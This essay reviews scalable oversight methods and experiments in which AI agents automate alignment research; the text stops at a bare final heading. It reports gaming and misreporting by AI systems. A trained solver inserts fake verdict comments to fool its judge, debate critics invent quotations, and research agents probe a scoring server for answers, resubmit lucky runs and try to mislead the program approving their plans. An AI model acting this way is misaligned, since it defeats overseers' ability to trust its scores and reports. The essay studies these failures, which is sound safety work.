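Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page report concluding that an old dam can safely hold two metres more water. A government official has to decide whether to accept it. She has an engineering degree and can read the report in a day, but she isn't an expert on floods or concrete.

The simplest way to help the official is to have another model write a critique. It might point out that all the concrete samples listed on page 143 came from the dry side of the dam. She can turn to page 143 to check this, then decide whether it matters. She no longer has to find that fault herself, but she still has to judge each objection, and the critique doesn't help with faults the critic missed.

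*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques found more faults in written answers than people who worked alone. The number of minor faults found increased most, but the number of serious faults also increased. People edited only 15.3% of the AI critiques they used. The critiques may have been good enough to use unchanged, or people may have accepted them too easily.

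OpenAI researchers then trained models to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. This supports keeping a person involved, at least for code that the person can read.

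A critic is less useful when its objection concerns something the person doesn't understand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist accepted three criticisms with the same comment, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The criticisms may well have been correct, but his approval adds little evidence that they were. The official would be in the same position if the critic objected to the statistics in the flood estimate.

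A critique can also make several people's opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement. But if sharing a critique does make ratings more alike, a group of people using the same one would provide less of an independent check than the same number of people working without it.

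### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge reads their arguments and picks the winner. Developers can use these verdicts to train the debaters. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that training debaters to win will teach them to tell the truth.

For the dam report, one model would argue that the higher water level is safe and the other that it isn't. The second might claim that the report underestimates floods. The first replies that the estimate uses 80 years of records, and the second answers that those records leave out a flood in 1954. The official can now look up whether there was a flood in 1954 and whether it appears in the report's table, instead of estimating floods herself. She still has to decide whether the omission is serious enough to reject the report, and the debaters can argue about that next.

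*AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the method with a theoretical result. If both debaters argued perfectly, a judge who could only check short arguments could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. This is possible because a debate follows only the disputed line of argument. The paper's one experiment was much more modest and used pictures of handwritten digits.

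The original theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out a number of computational steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a problem of size 100 might need 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced forms of debate in which this number grows much more slowly. If it grew with the cube of the problem's size, for example, the same problem would need a million steps. The honest debater can win even if its opponent is allowed exponentially many steps. But none of this theory predicts how often a real judge will be persuaded by a bad argument.

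Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. They often compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which would not help an official who already has the whole report.

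In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One set of questions concerned supersonic passenger aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that these aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In other experiments, people used a single adviser or discussed the debate in groups, and AI models replaced the human judges.

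| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People with a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People reading a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people reading a debate, then voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 reading a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading a debate | 85% | 79% |

The groups' votes counted for more when the voter was more confident. Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve the groups' answers. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be due to chance, but the improvements from debate shown in the table are probably real.

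This is good evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that debate makes them good overseers, because people were right only 58% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, 75% of judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, though only about 28% of judges were that confident. A supervisor could act on confident judgements and get more help with the rest.

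Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising with human judges than with weaker AI ones. The human judges did improve more, but the AI judges started with far more knowledge and were still more accurate after the debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found something similar with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. But a developer who cared only about accuracy on these claims would have chosen the AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, which were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

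### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when an opponent's arguments help an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another model of the same ability said whether it thought the solution was right. A weaker model then judged the solution. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the weaker judge saw only the solver's defence.

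With the critic's help, judges in three of five pairings of models accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked solutions much less once a critic was involved and only summarised its objections, which put them in a similar position to the scientist who approved criticisms outside his expertise.

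Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If the same were true of human judges, the official could get most of the benefit of a debate from one good critique. But the study had only five pairings, and all its tasks had answers a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues don't claim the results apply to harder-to-check work such as designing experiments.

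In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, debate had the highest success rate. However, success became less likely in all four games as the system grew stronger. Debate can therefore narrow the capability gap, but it may still fail if the gap is large enough.

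### Dividing the task

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI assistants to judge parts of a task that is too big or difficult for one person. It builds on the reward model from RLHF, which learns to predict people's ratings.

1. People rate answers to questions that they can judge easily, such as whether a table matches its source or whether the arithmetic on a page is correct. Developers use the ratings to train AI assistants that answer such questions well.
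2. The official divides the dam report into parts. One assistant checks the flood records, another the concrete samples, and a third the calculations for the foundations. She reads their short findings, checks a few for herself, and rates the whole report.
3. A new reward model learns to predict ratings like hers, and developers use it to train a system that writes better reports.
4. That system can then help people judge something harder, such as a plan for every dam on a river.

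This makes each human decision smaller, but many small errors can add up. If the report has 20 parts and each assistant is right 95% of the time, the chance that they are all right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%, assuming that their errors are independent. The official therefore needs to know which findings matter most, so that she can check those more carefully.

Some faults can't be found by checking each part separately. The flood estimate might assume that the dam's gates are open during a storm, while the calculations for the foundations assume that they are closed. Each could be correct by itself. Somebody has to compare the assumptions, and if that takes an expert on dams, dividing the task has not removed the need for one. The problem is worse for a research plan, since much of its quality depends on whether the question, the experiment and the measurements fit together.

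### Feedback based on written principles

People can write down what makes an answer good and have a model apply those principles, instead of judging individual answers themselves. Anthropic introduced this method as Constitutional AI in 2022. First, a model answers a question, criticises its answer according to a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model picks which of two answers better follows a principle, and its choices replace human ratings in training a reward model. Burns and colleagues point out that the method still begins with a model that has been through RLHF.

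The official could write a rule that safety reports must state the uncertainty of every estimate. A model would apply it to thousands of reports, and she would read only a sample of its decisions. This lets a few human judgements guide a lot of training, but it doesn't help her judge a difficult report. The model must itself judge whether the stated uncertainty is realistic, and if it can't, training will reward reports that merely sound careful.

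Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how badly training with an AI judge can go. The Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and the more often it accepted them, the higher the solver's reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. As training continued, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge's verdict, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

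The team then added a critic, which was the same model in a different role. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge now stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. These differences are small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

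However, the debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long objections that impressed the judge even when the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers made the judge weaker, critics invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches debaters to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

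The experiment used only mathematics, where a plausible argument is easier to test than in, say, a dispute about the value of a research plan. The solver and the judge were also similar models, so they might be prone to correlated errors of the kind Goel and colleagues measured. A human judge would make different mistakes, but a model in training could learn to exploit those too.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

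Critiques and debate are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Developers who use weak-to-strong supervision instead train a stronger model on the overseer's existing judgements, mistakes included, and hope that it will do better than the overseer.

The strong model may already be able to do the task and need only to learn what its developers want. An employer with poor French can show a native speaker that she wants letters written in French, even if her examples contain mistakes. The speaker may write good French, or he may think she wants the mistakes and copy them.

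Burns and colleagues introduced this way of studying the problem at OpenAI. Their co-authors included Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner. Since nobody has a superhuman model to experiment on, they used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. That score is the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

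$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{72 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.6$$

and the student has recovered 60% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

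Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. On predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This last task is the closest to real alignment work because RLHF depends on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

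The research group EleutherAI tried several other ways to improve the results and found that only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of helping consistently.

Burns and colleagues also explain why their experiments may be too easy. A superhuman model will have been trained on a huge amount of human writing and could learn to predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. The large models in the experiments had seen far fewer examples of small models' mistakes, so they were less likely to copy them. Their training data also included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas superhuman models may have no such examples for their most advanced abilities.

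Newer methods come much closer to matching the results of training on correct answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activity, whether that model's answer was right. They then trained stronger models on only the answers that the network rated most likely to be right. In general-knowledge tests of eight stronger models, five did about as well as if they had been trained on correct answers, one did better and two did worse.

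One of their results also shows why PGR needs care. The weak teacher scored 52.6%, while the student scored 79.4% before any training, 87.1% after training on the selected answers and 87.0% after training on correct ones. That is a PGR of 1.00, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without learning anything from the teacher:

$$\frac{79.4 - 52.6}{87.0 - 52.6} \approx 0.78$$

Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's original score, so their percentages can't be compared with PGR. Their method needs some questions with known answers. The network worked on new sets of questions in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Human overseers would therefore need reliable answers to questions that resemble the ones they can't judge.

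Whether weak supervision works also depends on the model being trained. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models with strong earlier training in a subject could learn from weak supervision, while others failed. Llama models quickly earned higher rewards in mathematics, but they had memorized many of their correct answers, and their written reasoning did not support those answers. These results fit the idea that weak supervision brings out what a model already knows. They also show that a rising score can be misleading.

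### Use in practice

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. This claim is too broad if those methods include feedback based on written principles, because Anthropic has said since 2023 that it trains Claude this way. The claim is more plausible for methods that help people judge work beyond their own ability, since feedback based on written principles mainly reduces the number of human judgements.

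Some research has come close to production. McAleese and colleagues used their critics to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but checking existing data is different from using critics regularly in training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Anthropic's production training system to test a weak-to-strong method that AI agents had devised. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. DeepMind's debate experiment used capable models but did not train a product.

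Companies use AI systems to monitor AI agents as they work, though more to catch bad behaviour than to help a person judge a difficult result. AI critiques are also common in ordinary software development, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of code changes as AI review spread.

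## AI systems that do alignment research

Debate, critiques and weak-to-strong supervision need more research before anyone could rely on them to oversee systems more capable than people. Some alignment researchers want AI to do that research. Doing the research would require more of an AI system than helping a person reach a verdict, because the system would also decide what to try, run the experiments and interpret the results.

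### The alignment MVP

In 2022, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an "alignment MVP", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike argued that the system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster than they do and try more things in parallel. People could then pick out its best ideas. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it.

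Leike also answered people who doubt that they could judge an AI system's proposals. He argued that if they can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't recognise one from a human colleague either, so human research would be stuck too. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, whereas an AI system may have learned in training to produce whatever its judges like. The same proposal therefore needs closer inspection if it comes from an AI system.

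Carlsmith still favours the plan. He defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People could try to do all the work themselves, or build an MVP to help with the rest. Carlsmith argues that building an MVP is no harder than solving the whole problem, so people who can solve the whole problem can also build an MVP, and would probably finish sooner with its help. They may be able to build one even if they can't solve the whole problem themselves.

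This is a good argument for trying to build an MVP before a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that either approach will work. Carlsmith accepts that even an MVP might not be enough. In that case, he thinks people should either not build superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating their brains on computers.

Like Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith fears that human researchers will run out of time once companies use AI to make AI more capable. An MVP could keep up, and people could read its results while it kept working, stepping in only when they found a problem.

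Whether people would find the problems in an AI's alignment research depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to raise or lower a number, such as how often a model deceives its users in a standard test. Most experimental science is less clear-cut because people must also interpret the results, but further experiments can settle many of their disagreements. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall plan for building superintelligence safely, can't be tested before people decide whether to trust it. They can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way fairly weak.

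Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can reach the same results with the model's help. Many experiments like this would show which forms of debate or critique let people judge work outside their own knowledge. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an MVP without major conceptual advances, but doesn't rule out needing some.

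### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike co-led, adopted his aim and lasted ten months. In May 2024 Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. According to Quartz, OpenAI said its other research groups would absorb the work.

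OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him anonymously that its share never came close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the share was 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

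The promise was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether 20% over four years meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, thanked him and described a different approach, which emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theorizing about future ones.

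The team's failure is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team never had the means to find out. It published the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. The history better illustrates another danger on Carlsmith's list, which is that a company could have AI systems capable of the research but not give them enough chips, staff or time. Automation makes this danger worse in one way, because AI researchers need chips to do any work, while human researchers can still read and think without them.

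### Nine agents and one score

Leike then took up the idea at Anthropic with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who left OpenAI in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 they and three colleagues reported an experiment with "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments.

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem because results can be scored by the performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion weights, and the stronger student had four billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On this kind of task, Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

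Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each in an isolated workspace and starting from a different broad research direction. They shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces. After training a student, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
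|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Task | Tune four existing methods | Invent and test methods |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each, including the chips for their experiments. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. If their time costs $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, that is $16,800 before the cost of any chips. So the agents were not much cheaper here, but they got a far better score and could have finished sooner with more agents. The two people were also only adjusting known methods to provide a baseline, so their score of 0.23 doesn't show what they could have achieved by inventing new ones.

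Many of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another method estimated which kinds of example the teacher tended to get wrong by comparing the teacher's labels with the student's own answers under several wordings. It then replaced the labels with its best guesses at the right answers, trained the student on those, and used the improved student to revise the guesses, reaching a PGR of 0.78.

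The researchers call a few of the methods "alien", but say they could understand them all and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for methods that can be scored. The researchers expect the claim to become less true if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

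### What the agents did to raise the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some found the correct answer to a test question by submitting their predictions to the server once with each possible answer to that question and seeing which gave the higher PGR. Others trained many students that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored highest, and used it to train the next generation.

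The researchers had set aside two more tasks, checking solutions to mathematics and programming problems, to test whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere. When agents worked on these tasks directly, they found ways to avoid weak-to-strong supervision. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. In programming, they ran the programs to check them, and identified which solutions came from the same model and how often each group was right.

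The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting how often agents could submit results made little difference unless they were allowed only about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The agents cheated even though the task had an unusually clear definition of success and the researchers had tried hard to prevent cheating.

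The 0.97 is probably also too high because the agents could submit as many times as they liked, so they were choosing methods partly by their scores on the test itself. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on the mathematics and programming tasks, allowing changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

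Anthropic's full-scale test used the method that had closed most of the gap between two small models, with a score of 0.78, rather than the one that had reached 0.97. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The method relies on the student model's own assessment of each example, and on Anthropic's production data those assessments were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the assessments too crudely.

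When the researchers let agents choose freely instead of giving them nine different starting directions, most soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers, and they improved more slowly. In this experiment, a person could reduce the problem of copies having the same ideas with a list of nine vague suggestions. Giving agents a large stock of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse.

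### Ten failures with public tests

Weak-to-strong supervision between two small models is quite different from making a deployed system behave well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether automated researchers could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, giving in to a user's false belief (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training (jailbreaks).

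For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to train a small model, spend about 30 minutes training it on one chip, and send it to a separate program for testing. Each failure had three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

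The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent couldn't get a good score by doing well on one test and ignoring another. This was a sensible precaution, because agents with only one test to aim at produced methods that didn't work well on others.

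The study had other safeguards that the April experiment lacked. Agents never saw the test questions. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

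The agents reduced all ten failures. The leading method for each also improved the model's score on a test the agents did not know about. The improvements mostly held up in conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But some reductions were partial. In one run on sycophancy, for instance, the agents closed 29% of the gap.

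Chen and colleagues also had a model try to align one slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples and raised Opus's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Petri had been an independent check in the main experiment, but here it supplied the score that Sonnet was trying to raise. The result also covers only the ten known failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

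### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These people had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The $4 covers running Claude but not the chip on which the agent trained its models, so it isn't directly comparable to the $22 an hour in April. But testing the human ideas also required chips, and even at $22 an hour, an agent would cost about a seventh as much as a person.

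Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw its results, whereas the agents could test an idea, see its score and try again. An experienced researcher would change her method if she learned that it had made the model worse at mathematics. Without that feedback, the human ideas did badly, and on three of the seven failures none of them both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

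The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts at each failure. Scores vary by chance, so the top one is likely to be both good and lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and luck moved their scores with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear about five points better than it is. People supplied only about four ideas per failure, and the best of four would gain about two points from luck.

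Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. This gives AI a smaller role than that of an alignment MVP, which would do all three tasks.

The researchers also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Both still drew on human ideas, because they began by reading the published research, and the agents mostly found good versions of ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a single earlier approach, and when the researchers removed the reading stage from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%.

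A monitor looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods the agents tried, and the researchers excluded the 39 cases (2.4%) it confirmed. Most were fairly harmless. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

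The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the model that confirmed each case, so the two may have shared the kind of blind spots that worry Goel and colleagues. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on a high score could tamper with the tests.

The paper's title now covers only "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones people already know how to measure. Agents given a list of tests can't fix a failure nobody has thought to test for. Some failures may be too rare or minor to notice in today's models but dangerous in more capable ones.

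### Questions without a score

Much of alignment research can't be measured by a score. Someone has to decide what would count as evidence, or notice that an experiment doesn't answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make such judgments by giving them the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and so knew the subjects well, graded the agents' work.

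One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data that a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and access to chips for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference.

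The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But they praised the agents' reading of earlier research and found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the ones they had early on themselves. The agents also handled all the engineering with almost no human help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing.

The agents tested their first ideas on small or artificial datasets and, when those ideas failed, gave up on them too soon. In the work on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. For the other paper, the agent tested a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

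Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded mostly by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A human researcher with the same reviews and several days left might well have tried something else.

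The reviews suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would help Leike's plan. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To rule out that possibility, Kirgis and colleagues would need to give the same reviewers some good papers.

The agents were fairly honest. They withdrew their ambitious early claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. In the April experiment, by contrast, agents manipulated the score in several ways. One likely reason is that they could check the score hundreds of times and learn how to raise it, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

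Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the software around Claude had caused the problem, they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the most promising one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

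Wen and colleagues suggested that agents might not need "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, if they could try enough different ones. That may be true when a server can score every idea within hours. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues most needed taste when they had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly.

In Carlsmith's terms, the two Anthropic studies concern research aimed at improving a number, while Kirgis and colleagues tested work closer to ordinary experimental science. Carlsmith expects people to be able to judge such experiments, and the graders did so without trouble, but in 2026 the agents couldn't yet produce good work. Neither company's agents were given conceptual research, which Carlsmith expects people to find hardest to judge.

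### Whether capabilities would speed up more

Developers can measure whether a model writes better programs or predicts text more accurately, and agents can work continuously to improve those scores. It is harder to measure whether a model would behave well when unobserved. If agents do best on tasks that can be scored, automated research could make AI more capable faster than it makes AI safe. Leike acknowledged this danger when he proposed the alignment MVP.

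Suppose that at today's pace it would take eight years to build dangerously capable AI and six years to learn how to align it.

| Speed of research compared with today | Years to dangerous AI | Years to alignment | Alignment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 6 | 2 years early |
| Capabilities 10 times, alignment unchanged | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 years late |
| Capabilities 10 times, alignment 3 times | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 years late |
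| Capabilities 4 times, alignment 3 times | 2 | 2 | Just in time |

In this example, automating both kinds of research makes alignment research three times faster but still turns a two-year lead into a delay of more than a year. Someone who could prevent all automated research would have good reason to do so.

Leike replied that alignment researchers don't have that choice. Most of their experimental work resembles other machine learning research, so by the time an AI system can do it well, companies will already be using AI to improve capabilities. Kirgis and colleagues mention that OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. If capability research is going to speed up anyway, the useful comparison is between the table's second and third rows, where automating alignment research cuts the delay from 5.2 years to 1.2.

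This reply assumes that work on an alignment MVP doesn't bring automated capability research closer. Such work might, since an agent that is good at alignment experiments will be good at other experiments too. Carlsmith thinks the effect is probably small, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that alignment researchers can add little.

He also doubts that capability research has such a large advantage. It too needs judgement about what to try and how to interpret results, and agents cheat on programming tasks whatever the programs are for. Companies that want reliable agents have to solve these problems anyway, and alignment researchers can use the solutions. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method in half an hour on one chip, a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a leading model.

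Carlsmith sees limits to this reassurance. A company can rerun a capability experiment ruined by a mistake, but if the evidence that a powerful system is safe is mistaken, there may be no second chance. Companies may also not learn how to judge difficult research until their systems are already dangerous.

Chen and colleagues also warn that quick experiments may work only for the easier failures. A serious failure might show up only after an agent has worked for days. Their five agents scored about 150 methods in at most two days. If each test took three days, five agents each testing one method at a time would need three months to test as many.

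How uneven the speed-up will be depends largely on how much of the work in each field can be scored. Agents have beaten experts at speeding up the training of small language models, which is capability research, and they did well on the ten failures, which is alignment research. They failed at open-ended questions, which exist in both fields. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known measures. If it depends mostly on improving known measures, capability research could speed up a great deal while the harder parts of alignment still depend on people.

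A slower pace of capability research would help in either case. In the last row of the table, alignment research is no faster than in the row above, but it finishes in time because developers have held capability research to four times its present speed instead of ten. Carlsmith wants both slower capability research and automated alignment research, and regards restraint as extremely important even for a company that already has an alignment MVP. He hopes automated alignment research would shorten the slowdown people need, because he doubts they could sustain a long one.

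## Each AI system vouching for the next

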